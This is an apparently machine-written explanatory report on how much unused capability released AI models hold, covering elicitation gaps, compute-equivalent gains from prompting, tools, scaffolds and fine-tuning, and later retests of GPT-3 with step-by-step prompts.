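# How much unused capability released AI models hold, and for how long

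## What it means for a released model to have unused capability

A released AI model has unused capability when it could do more than people currently get from it. Researchers keep finding prompts, tools and extra training that takes little compute to improve the performance of models finished months or years earlier, and most users never try the techniques specialists already know. Writers on AI often call this shortfall a "capability overhang". Its size matters to anyone judging a model before release, because a safety test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do.

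### How developers build and run a model

The models in this report are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. The strengths are numbers called weights, and training adjusts them when the network gets an example wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, divides training into stages. In pre-training, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes the base model for use. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples (such as radiology images), and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

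The weights of a released version normally don't change. Running the model is called inference, and the computation each run uses is inference compute. The user supplies a prompt, the text the model works from. Most products also wrap the model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps. A scaffolded model that pursues a goal with little supervision is an agent. The public therefore usually uses a system rather than a model alone. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, filters and web access. Some developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone can run and alter these open-weight models. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access.

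### Why performance can rise while the weights stay fixed

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) explain in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a language model is, at its core, a mathematical function. It takes a list of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a score for every token that could come next. In symbols, this is pθ(x₁, …, xₙ) = z, where θ stands for the weights, x₁ to xₙ for the tokens so far, and z for the list of scores. Separate software outside the function splits the text into tokens, turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. A commercial product may also add hidden instructions, content filters or a program that runs any code the model writes.

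Fixing θ fixes the function, but people can still choose its input, how many times to run it, and what to do with the output. A prompt that asks for reasoning "step by step" changes the input, since each intermediate step the model writes becomes input for the next one. Majority voting changes the number of runs and submits the most common answer, so if fifty solutions give the answer "5" and twenty give "4", the system submits "5". A calculator or web browser processes the output and returns the result to the model.

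Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call such techniques post-training enhancements and sort them into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, methods for choosing among candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but in their survey it typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Prompting methods need no retraining. The increase in running costs varied more, from none to roughly a hundredfold.

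Elicitation means finding the prompts, tools, scaffolds or fine-tuning that bring out what a model can do. A released model's latent capability is whatever it could do under some affordable elicitation method but has not yet been shown to do. The elicitation gap is the difference between the best performance anyone has shown with the model and the best it could reach.

These definitions depend on what a model "could" do. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability just when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", though they do not assume that a model is an agent with intentions. On this account, a failed test is weak evidence of inability, because the test conditions may have been unfavorable. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI performance, calls a capability claim that omits the elicitation method "really just a claim about a testing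 configuration". The audit also distinguishes a model's elicitation gap from a gap in the literature, where slow publication, limited access or sparse reporting may leave published results behind what elicitation could already achieve.

### Three meanings of "capability overhang"

Jack Clark (2023), in *Import AI 321*, applied the phrase to GPT-4 in the week after its release. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew "the true extent of GPT-4's capability surface". He called the existing applications "the comparatively dumb ones" and wrote that cleverer ones would emerge over months and years "through a process of collective discovery". For the same reason, he wrote, nobody could list the plausible misuses either. Clark was describing an elicitation gap, meaning abilities that no one, including the developer, had yet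 brought out.

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) uses "capability overhang" in a different sense, to mean the gap between "what AI tools can do" and what the ordinary user does with them. Its main measurement compares heavy ChatGPT users with median users on the same subscription, though OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this "doesn't accurately measure the true capability ceiling of AI tools". In *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, more bluntly places the overhang "between those who are taking advantage of these tools and everybody else". This is an adoption gap, the difference between the best performance anyone has shown and what most users get. Closing it requires access, training and incentives, since the methods for reaching that performance already exist.

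People can also use a model heavily and gain little. Microsoft's *Five ways we're confusing AI capability and AI reality* reports a talk by the company's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who described a version of the "capability overhang" in which models can do more than people use them for. This is an adoption gap. Scott also distinguished activity from value, since a firm can produce a lot with AI without solving anyone's problem, and he named legacy systems, governance and slow organisational change as the obstacles. OpenAI likewise accepts that greater capability alone does not bring productivity. Economists study this delay between a technology's arrival and its productive use as a diffusion lag.

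These meanings are easy to confuse. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote about a "model overhang" in a blog post. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability* explained the term as abilities that people will unlock later through new prompts, fine-tuning or the right use cases, while Storyboard18's *Satya Nadella flags model overhang risk in 2026* took the post to mean that capability is advancing faster than real-world impact.

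The conclusions depend heavily on which meaning applies. If every ChatGPT subscriber copied the heaviest users, the adoption gap would shrink, but the elicitation gap might hardly move. An adoption gap also gives little protection against misuse, because misuse takes only one competent person who knows the method. A forecast of national productivity depends mostly on adoption and reorganisation, and could be right even if the elicitation gap were zero.

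The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that tests before release often overstate how useful a system will be in practice. One model can have both this gap and an elicitation gap, even though they sound like opposites. Its score on a coding benchmark can overstate how well it handles messy office work and still be well below what it would score on the same benchmark with a better scaffold.

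### Inference, systems and assets

Most AI safety rules and company policies apply to the model itself, on the assumption that training determines what it can do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue in *Position* that this assumption is weakening. They use "non-model gains" for improvements that come from neither pre-training nor standard post-training, and group them by source.

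Inference gain comes from using more computation when the model runs. One example is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model that matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini once researchers applied recursive self-aggregation. Extra computation at inference did little for earlier models, and later ones benefited from it because they had been trained with reinforcement learning.

Systems gain comes from what someone builds around a model, called a scaffold, or from fine-tuning the model for a narrow purpose. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers. Goemans and colleagues accept that most products built on AI models don't advance the frontier of capability. They worry about the few that do, because the method for building a scaffold spreads freely once it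 is known, unlike a proprietary model.

Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers do not have. A government might run a model inside its own cyber range (a closed network for rehearsing attacks) or give it classified weapons data. This is the least documented of the categories. To suggest how large asset gain could be, Goemans and colleagues cite the finding by Davidson and colleagues that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. This is weak evidence, because gains of that order in Davidson and colleagues' survey came from fine-tuning on scientific papers and appeared on a hard mathematics benchmark. On two easier benchmarks, the same fine-tuning was equivalent to about a fivefold increase in compute.

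Real systems combine these sources. For example, an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities needs a good scaffold to recognise a flaw and a lot of inference compute to search many codebases.

Goemans and colleagues concede much of the objection that the base model sets the limit, acknowledging that Big Sleep and other celebrated demonstrations ran on models at or near the frontier. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos think it practically impossible to enhance GPT-2, a model from 2019, enough to match GPT-4 at competitive programming. So latent capability has a ceiling, which depends on the model and the task. Goemans and colleagues reply that non-model gains still let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even where only the newest models reach the highest level. That seems right, and it shifts attention from the best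 possible result to who can reach a dangerous level.

### When an enhanced system is still the same model

Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and weights, and treat prompts, scaffolds and sampling methods as background conditions. This definition is clear, but it means that even the lightest fine-tuning produces a different model. That makes it awkward for anyone deciding whether to publish weights, since fine-tuning is an obvious use for them.

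Lifland and colleagues, who were working on risk assessment for SaferAI, use cost to decide whether an enhanced system counts as an improved version of the old model or as a new one. It counts as the old model if the enhancement has a one-time cost of at most 10% of the original training cost and raises the cost of inference by a factor of at most 100. In a footnote, they call these numbers "very arbitrary" and say that the inference limit in particular depends on the use case or the threat. The rule classifies techniques from the two surveys as follows.

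| Technique | One-time cost (share of original training) | Inference cost (multiple) | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | none | 10 | yes |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | about 0.01% | 1 | yes |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned science papers | about 10% | 1 | borderline |
| LATS, an agent scaffold that plans, remembers and retries | none | about 80 (Davidson and colleagues) or 160 (Lifland and colleagues) | depends on the estimate |
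| Having a second model pick the best of 100 solutions | about 0.05% | 200 | no |

Lifland and colleagues proposed the rule but apply it loosely, since they count the last two in their own survey. Under the rule, a second training stage that uses about as much compute as pre-training clearly makes a new model. A participant in the discussion of *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that xAI had used about that much compute on reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4.

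The rule doesn't distinguish skills a model already had from skills it was taught. The 13-billion-parameter model Orca improved greatly after its developers fine-tuned it on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at about 2.5% of its original training cost. That passes the rule easily, yet much of the skill arguably came from the teachers and was never latent in Orca. This is a problem for a theory of what a model "has", but it hardly matters for assessing risk, because a cheaply improved model is equally dangerous however it acquired the skill. The limits of 10% and a hundredfold are therefore usable as a convention for assessing risk, as long as one remembers that they measure what can be added cheaply.

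### Why latent capability depends on a budget and an actor

The 10% limit on enhancement spending is a share of training cost, so as models grow, only richer actors can afford to spend up to it. Davidson and colleagues put the compute for training GPT-4 at around $50 million, which would allow an enhancement costing $5 million. A company or a government can afford that, but a hobbyist cannot. Developing a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the same percentage would allow tens of millions.

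The inference limit depends on how often someone needs the result. Suppose an ordinary answer costs one cent and an enhanced answer costs a dollar. An attacker who wants one working exploit pays a dollar. A company that answers ten million questions a day would pay $10 million a day instead of $100,000, so it would not use the enhancement. The attacker can therefore use an ability that the company's product, for practical purposes, lacks.

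Much of the disagreement about the size of the overhang is about whether to count capability that is very expensive to use. In the replies to *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, one contributor guessed that inference spending comparable to human wages, or well above them, might buy the abilities of models 6 to 12 months ahead, but called this "somewhat impractical" because of the price. Another refused to count such spending because it is "super inefficient". Both positions are sensible for products, but they wouldn't reassure someone worried about an intelligence agency that needs to succeed only once.

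Actors differ in access, skill and knowledge as well as money. A customer who reaches a model through a company's servers can change the prompt and build a scaffold, but can fine-tune the model only if the company allows it. Because skill varies, Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a given person can do with it. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with the help of a model that could not create it alone. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate scaffold around Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and used it for espionage. The attackers already knew what that combination could do, while the public had no record of it.

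For these reasons, Goemans and colleagues would replace the question of what a model is capable of with "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" The timespan matters because new techniques keep appearing, and a method nobody has thought of this year may be free to download next year. A usable claim about latent capability would be, for example, that five skilled programmers with $100,000 and a copy of the weights could get this model to find exploitable flaws in widely used software within twelve months. The answer may change with the budget, the team or the deadline, even if the weights stay the same.

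## How an improvement is converted into training compute

Davidson and colleagues converted each technique's gain into training compute so that they could compare gains across benchmarks. A ten-point gain on a mathematics test may differ greatly in importance from a ten-point gain on a test of general knowledge, because points are harder to win on some tests than on others. Some benchmarks don't use percentages at all. Larger training runs raise scores fairly predictably on most benchmarks, so one can estimate how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the technique.

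### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues call the answer the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Calculating it takes four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance p without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model with the same training compute C, this time with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the enhancement would reach p*.
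4. Divide C′ by C. The CEG is C′/C.

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. If a model that took 10²² FLOP to train scores 60% with a new prompting method, and models of the same design need 5 × 10²² FLOP to score 60% without it, the method has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 5. A CEG of 1 means the method made no difference, and a CEG below 1 means it lowered the score.

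The definition assumes that the developer uses compute as well as possible at every scale. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger network on less text or a smaller network on more. Training is "compute-optimal" when no other balance of network size and text would give a better model.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, though OpenAI has published neither figure. A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 10 on a benchmark is therefore roughly the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on that benchmark. The comparison doesn't extend to other tasks, because extra training compute tends to help with almost everything, while learning to use a calculator improves a model's arithmetic and little else.

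The CEG can also measure latent capability after the fact. If someone finds a better prompting method a year after a model's release, the method's CEG measures how much more the model could already have done on that benchmark on the day of release, because its weights haven't changed. This is a minimum, since someone may later find a still better method.

### Two ways of estimating it

Step 3 is difficult because it would cost far too much to train a series of frontier models to measure how much training compute a prompt is equivalent to. Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's published results instead of running their own experiments. They mostly used these results in one of two ways.

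The simpler way is to find a paper in which a small model with the enhancement beats a larger model without it, which gives a lower bound on the CEG. For example, Toolformer fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters (weights), to call a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. The fine-tuned model outscored GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates. GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train and GPT-3 about 3.1 × 10²³, or 20 times as much. Since GPT-3 still scored lower, a model without tools would need more than 20 times GPT-J's training compute to match the fine-tuned model, so the CEG is above 20.

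Toolformer gained less on other tests. In question answering it beat a model with about 7 times its training compute, and in translation it showed no significant improvement, even though it could call a translation tool. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of this one enhancement therefore ranges from 1 to more than 20, depending on the test. GPT-J and GPT-3 also differ in design and training data, so some of the factor of 20 may come from those differences rather than from tool use.

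The other way assumes that a score rises by the same number of points each time training compute grows by the same factor. In symbols, P = a + b log C, where P is the score and a and b are constants for the benchmark. Suppose that multiplying compute by k adds D points and that the enhancement adds d points. Then b = D / log k, and the compute worth d points satisfies log(C′/C) = d/b. It follows that

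CEG = k^(d/D).

Davidson and colleagues applied this log-linear formula to verifiers, which are models that rate candidate solutions so the system can submit the best one. Early verifiers learned only whether a solution's final answer was right. Hunter Lightman and colleagues had people mark every step of the reasoning and trained the verifier on those marks, which raised the score on a mathematics benchmark by about 8 points. With the older kind of verifier, the smaller model scored 52%, and a model with roughly 200 times its pre-training compute scored 72%. So k is 200, D is 20 and d is 8, and the CEG is 200^(8/20), or about 8. This doesn't include any gain from the older verifier.

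### What the 2023 survey found

The table gives the survey's main estimates under its five types of enhancement. "Over" marks a lower bound.

| Type | Technique | CEG | One-time cost (share of original training) | Inference cost (multiple) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
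| Tools | Fine-tuning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | over 13 on long-form questions | 0.01% | 1 |
| Tools | Looking up similar text in a database | over 43 on one text-prediction test | under 3.3% | under 1.1 |
| Prompting | Showing the model a few solved examples | over 26 on a set of language tests | none | 5 to 50 |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
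| Scaffolding | LATS agent | over 10 on programming | none | 80 |
| Choosing solutions | Having a verifier pick the best of 100 | over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
| Choosing solutions | Training the verifier on every step | about 8 on mathematics | 0.001% | 1 |
| Choosing solutions | AlphaCode's selection methods | about 6 on coding | 0.45% | under 2 |
| Data | Fine-tuning on cleaned science papers | over 67 on mathematics, about 5 on science | 10% | 1 |
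| Data | Learning from a larger model's explanations (Orca) | about 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1 |
| Data | Fine-tuning on coding puzzles the model wrote | over 22 on coding | 0.04% | 1 |
| Data | Training on instructions and human preferences (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | 1 |

Most of the gains exceed 5 and several exceed 20. In a summary of the survey, Davidson and colleagues put the typical range at 5 to 30 on relevant benchmarks. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. For GPT-4 that would be less than $500,000 of compute, while a training run five times as large would cost about $250 million. These costs exclude human labour, which can be considerable. The step-by-step verifier needed 800,000 human marks, or about 1,100 hours of work even at five seconds a mark.

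Some techniques reduce the training compute needed to reach a given score by using more compute each time the model runs. AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, generates many candidate programs and submits a few of them. A version with 300 million parameters that generated a million candidates per problem outscored one with 9 billion parameters that generated a thousand. The larger version had taken about 100 times as much compute to train, so generating a thousand times as many candidates had a CEG above 100. The extra compute per problem may be worthwhile for someone with a few hard problems to solve.

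The gains also vary widely between tests. Showing GPT-3 a few solved examples was equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of more than 26 on the set of language tests in the table, but only about 2 on two other benchmarks. The text database greatly improved predictions of Wikipedia articles but hardly helped on two other datasets.

Researchers published these results between 2020 and 2023, for GPT-3, Google's PaLM and other models up to GPT-4. Instruction training was already standard by the time of the survey, and developers have since trained models to reason step by step. Adding these techniques to a current model is unlikely to produce the gains in the table, because the developer has usually applied many of them before release. The table does show that models of that period had large amounts of latent capability on particular tasks, and that people brought it out cheaply.

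### Reasoning models

The survey predates reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated the CEG of this kind of training in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025).

Epoch AI's researchers plotted the scores of ordinary GPT models against their pre-training compute and fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. This suits test scores better than a straight line, which would eventually predict scores above 100%. They read off the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divided it by the training compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. The ratio was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions.

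The calculation was repeated on two sets of competition mathematics problems and for other OpenAI reasoning models. It was also applied to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the assumption that this model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training. The estimates ran from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the models' training compute.

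Training and longer thinking contributed about equally to that gain, according to Epoch AI, which compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without "extended thinking". For a tenfold gain, this means roughly a factor of three each, since the factors multiply. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two, because even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20.

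Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argues that reinforcement learning gave models a notable boost of its own, but helped mainly by letting them use more inference compute to think longer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* he estimated from OpenAI's benchmark data that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that there is little data behind this ratio, and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. The disagreement matters for who can afford the gain, because a developer pays for training once, while someone has to pay for longer thinking at every use.

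It is less clear how much of the tenfold gain was latent in GPT-4o. Customers who could only prompt GPT-4o probably could not have got most of the gain, because extra computation at inference did little for models without reasoning training. OpenAI could have, because it had the weights. It is also unclear whether o1 counts as the same model, since Epoch AI's figure of "less than 20%" could be above or below Lifland and colleagues' 10% limit.

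The gain also depended heavily on the task. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on every benchmark in its collection that had suitable pairs. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of these benchmarks, and rose by more than five percentage points on most of the others. They barely changed on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken, or on a creative writing benchmark. OpenAI likewise reported that an early version of o1 brought little improvement in personal writing and editing. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Most benchmarks consist of such tasks, so the share of everyday work that reasoning training hardly helps is probably larger than a tenth.

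The factor of 10 is uncertain for two reasons. Newer GPT models had better pre-training methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve overstates the effect of compute and may understate the gain from reasoning. Developers also changed several things within the same few months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a one-off jump in performance with reasoning models, but noted that heavier reinforcement learning and greater inference compute arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

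As developers spend more on reinforcement learning, it also becomes less clear what "training compute" in the definition should include. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares ways to split a fixed compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning, using small models of 20 million to 680 million parameters. The best split changed as budgets grew, with reinforcement learning's share rising from 5% to 32% for the smallest model.

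The results also depended on how the researchers counted success. More reinforcement learning kept raising the share of problems that a model solved on its first attempt. In the larger models, it barely raised the share solved at least once in 16 attempts, and sometimes lowered it slightly, while more pre-training could do better. The same reinforcement learning might therefore have a high CEG for a user who needs the first answer to be right, but a CEG near 1 for someone who can try 16 times and check the results.

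### When extra training barely helps

The log-linear formula is very sensitive to D, the points that extra training adds, because D is in the denominator of an exponent. If the larger model in the verifier example had gained 10 points from its 200-fold advantage in compute, instead of 20, the verifier's 8-point improvement would have had a CEG of 200^(8/10), or about 70. If the larger model had gained only 4 points, the same improvement would have had a CEG of 40,000.

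Google made Minerva by fine-tuning PaLM on cleaned science papers. On MATH, a benchmark of hard competition problems, Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat plain PaLM with 540 billion, which is solid evidence for a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 67. But when Davidson and colleagues fitted the log-linear formula to PaLM's scores on the same benchmark, they got a CEG of 1,700 for the fine-tuning alone and 1,200,000 for fine-tuning with majority voting.

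This number is oddly high. The smallest version of PaLM took about 4 × 10²² FLOP to train, and multiplying that by 1,200,000 gives a training run more than two thousand times as large as GPT-4's. There isn't enough text in existence for such a run, as Epoch AI notes about very large CEGs in general, so the comparison is hypothetical. Davidson and colleagues themselves call some of these estimates implausibly high and conclude that the log-linear formula probably fails to describe how PaLM's scores grew.

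The same fine-tuning and voting had a CEG of 6 on GSM8k, a benchmark of primary-school word problems, and 12 on a set of science and mathematics questions. Minerva did improve greatly on hard mathematics, but most of the difference between 6 and 1,200,000 comes from how little extra training raised the plain models' scores there. Before trusting a very large CEG, one should check whether plain models' scores on that benchmark rise with compute at all.

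### Poorly matched models

The estimate for step-by-step reasoning was wrong for another reason. The original figure of about 9 came from PaLM. On two sets of arithmetic problems, reasoning step by step improved the version with 62 billion parameters more than increasing its size to 540 billion would have. But Google trained every size of PaLM on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest one. With enough text, the largest model would have scored higher, and a model answering without step-by-step reasoning would have needed less compute to match one that used it.

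Davidson and colleagues therefore made a second estimate from a later set of models that they expected to be less undertrained. They drew a line between the scores of a 52-billion-parameter model and a 175-billion-parameter model, both without step-by-step reasoning, and placed the smaller model's step-by-step score on that line. The CEG was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. The result on the eighth, a set of algebra problems called Aqua, was meaningless because the larger model had scored worse than the smaller one without step-by-step reasoning, so the line sloped downwards. The CEG there was 0.05, which would normally mean that step-by-step reasoning did severe harm, but it raised the 175-billion-parameter model's score on Aqua by more than ten percentage points.

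Better training doesn't fully explain the estimate's fall from 9 to less than 2. The new benchmarks also contained less mathematics and symbol manipulation, where step-by-step reasoning helps most, and a line through only two points gives an unreliable estimate. Still, anyone who relied on the first estimate would have greatly overestimated how much the technique helps with general knowledge questions.

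Comparisons between separately released models are also unreliable because models with the same training compute can perform very differently. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between 2022 and early 2025. They used a regression to account for each model's compute, release period and developer, then examined the remaining differences. Among major developers, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On a mathematics benchmark, the factor was 186. Some of this spread comes from fine-tuning and specialisation, which are themselves enhancements. But with a spread this wide, a CEG of 5 or 10 from a single pair of models could easily reflect an unusually good or bad comparison model.

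This affects Epoch AI's estimate of the gain from reasoning training. Epoch AI compared o1 with a curve for the whole GPT family, but divided by GPT-4o's compute. If GPT-4o was already better than the curve predicted, the CEG includes that advantage as well as the effect of reasoning training. Two model families gave similar central estimates, but with so few models this is only slightly reassuring.

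Selective publication also pushes the numbers up. People who invent a technique tend to report the benchmarks on which it does well. They are also more likely to include a comparison with a larger plain model if their technique wins, and Davidson and colleagues needed such a comparison to calculate a CEG. InstructGPT's figure of 3,900 is an extreme example, because it comes from how often people preferred the model's answers, which is what OpenAI had trained the model for. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Epoch AI also worries that developers tune models to benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real use, but guesses that this calls for only slightly more scepticism.

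### Gains that change with scale

A technique can help large models more than small ones, as step-by-step reasoning usually did. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools at all. In such cases the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) varies with model size, and its definition becomes ambiguous. Davidson and colleagues define it as the extra training compute a plain model needs to match an enhanced one, but one could equally define it as the training compute the enhancement saves in reaching a fixed score.

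Suppose a plain model gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, an enhanced model gains 15, and both start from zero. After three tenfold increases, the plain model has 30 points and the enhanced model has 45. The plain model needs another one and a half tenfold increases to reach 45, so the CEG is about 32. A factor of 10 is also a correct answer, because the enhanced model needs only two tenfold increases to reach 30 points, one fewer than the plain model.

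*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) replaces the single compute-equivalent gain (CEG) with a function f(C). A new training method using compute C/f(C) matches the performance of the old method using compute C. An ordinary CEG is the value of f at one chosen C. If the old method's performance levels off below the target, f has no value for that target.

Experiments measured how much the function changes in one important case, the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In models of up to about 29 million parameters, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM when the target was easy and 29 times as efficient when it was harder. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

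Such extrapolations depend heavily on the estimated slopes and the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the total efficiency gain over LSTMs at a factor of 3,360 for 2023 budgets. When they changed the difference between the two designs' slopes by up to 25%, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860, even with the curve held fixed at a point within the range of their experiments. For a single series of hypothetical models, the gain grew by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stayed at a factor of 2 when measured against a standard Transformer.

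Some improvements may be worth less at larger scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models from scratch using public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. They used five compute budgets and repeated most runs from different random starting points to put error bars on the results. At their largest budget, 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data were worth a factor of 12.0 and six years of better recipes a factor of 3.7. They suspect that careful data selection helps large models less, because a small network has less capacity to waste on poor text.

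This is much closer to the ideal measurement in the four steps than anything in the 2023 survey. But both this work and the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues concern pre-training, and both used models far smaller than those that companies release. Epoch AI's February 2026 review of progress in AI software found that no existing estimate fully captured improvements in post-training, and that there was too little public data on post-training compute to establish a trend. The evidence on techniques that people apply to finished models still consists mostly of comparisons between other people's results.

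### Tasks that no plain model can attempt

The CEG has no meaning when no amount of training would let a plain model do the task. A language model without a scaffold can't browse the web, run a program or operate laboratory equipment. The survey describes agents that played Minecraft and agents that planned and carried out chemical syntheses, but gives no CEG for them. It could give one for the LATS agent because LATS was tested partly on short programming problems, which a plain model can also attempt. The estimate for LATS was at least 10 on programming and about 400 on a question-answering benchmark, where Davidson and colleagues had only two data points for the log-linear formula.

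Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing scaffolds with one another instead. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues have since done this with data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs 18 models on several agent benchmarks, usually with more than one scaffold. They measured accuracy and price, but not training compute. In the best cases, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to one built for the benchmark gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. After they controlled for price and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in accuracy than the choice of model.

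A hundredfold reduction in price is not a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 100, because the accuracy stays the same. The comparison also depends on its baseline, a general-purpose scaffold that already gave models access to tools. The other scaffolds would have looked much better against a simpler baseline. Some of the specialised scaffolds may also fit their benchmarks too closely to work well on other tasks.

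The effect of a scaffold also varies between models. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, switching to a specialised scaffold made some models more accurate and others less accurate. On ScienceAgentBench, which tests scientific programming, the switch made every model cheaper to run and more accurate. A gain measured with one model can therefore be a poor guide to the same scaffold's effect on another, even if both models took the same compute to train.

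A scaffold can change how many tokens a model uses much more than it changes the model's accuracy. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two recent models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. For a given model, the share of tasks solved differed by no more than 8 percentage points between scaffolds, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A CEG based on accuracy would miss nearly all of that difference in tokens, which matters to anyone with a fixed budget and many tasks.

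## What old models were later found able to do

The most direct evidence of latent capability comes from retesting released models with better methods. Few cases have both an earlier and a later score for the same weights, or at least the same base model. In those that do, the better result came between two months and almost two years after release. Some later attempts found no improvement.

### GPT-3 and step-by-step reasoning

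OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Almost two years later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to its prompts (*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, 2022). They ran the model twice per question, once to write out its reasoning and once to extract a final answer. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 3.3% to 19.0%.

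Examples that showed the reasoning helped more. With eight solved problems in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 8.1% when the examples gave only answers and 44.3% when they also included the reasoning. Google researchers had introduced this method a few months earlier. So the model could already solve nearly half of these problems on the day of its release, with a prompt that anyone could have typed.

The one-sentence prompt helped even more with text-davinci-002, a newer version OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Its MultiArith score rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K, which is harder, it solved 40.7% of the problems instead of 10.4%. These gains were found only a few months after its release, because the method was already known when the model came out.

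The trick's discovery is hard to date exactly, because two other researchers had proposed a similar prompt in 2021, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", but hadn't measured its effect across tasks. Kojima and colleagues later tested that prompt on text-davinci-002, and it scored 72.2%. The exact wording mattered a good deal. "Let's think" scored 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, about the same as no added sentence. A tester who tried only one or two phrases could have missed most of the improvement.

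The "before" score can also be misleadingly low. On StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions, text-davinci-002 scored 12.7% without step-by-step reasoning and 54.8% with it. But it scored 54.3% without reasoning when the researchers ended the prompt with "The answer is", so nearly all of the apparent gain came from a poor baseline. On MultiArith, the same change raised the baseline only to 22.7%, so the gain from reasoning there was real.

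The sentence made no useful difference to many older models, including GPT-2, GPT-J and the three smaller versions of GPT-3. GPT-2's score on MultiArith fell from 3.2% to 2.2%.

### GPT-4 as an agent

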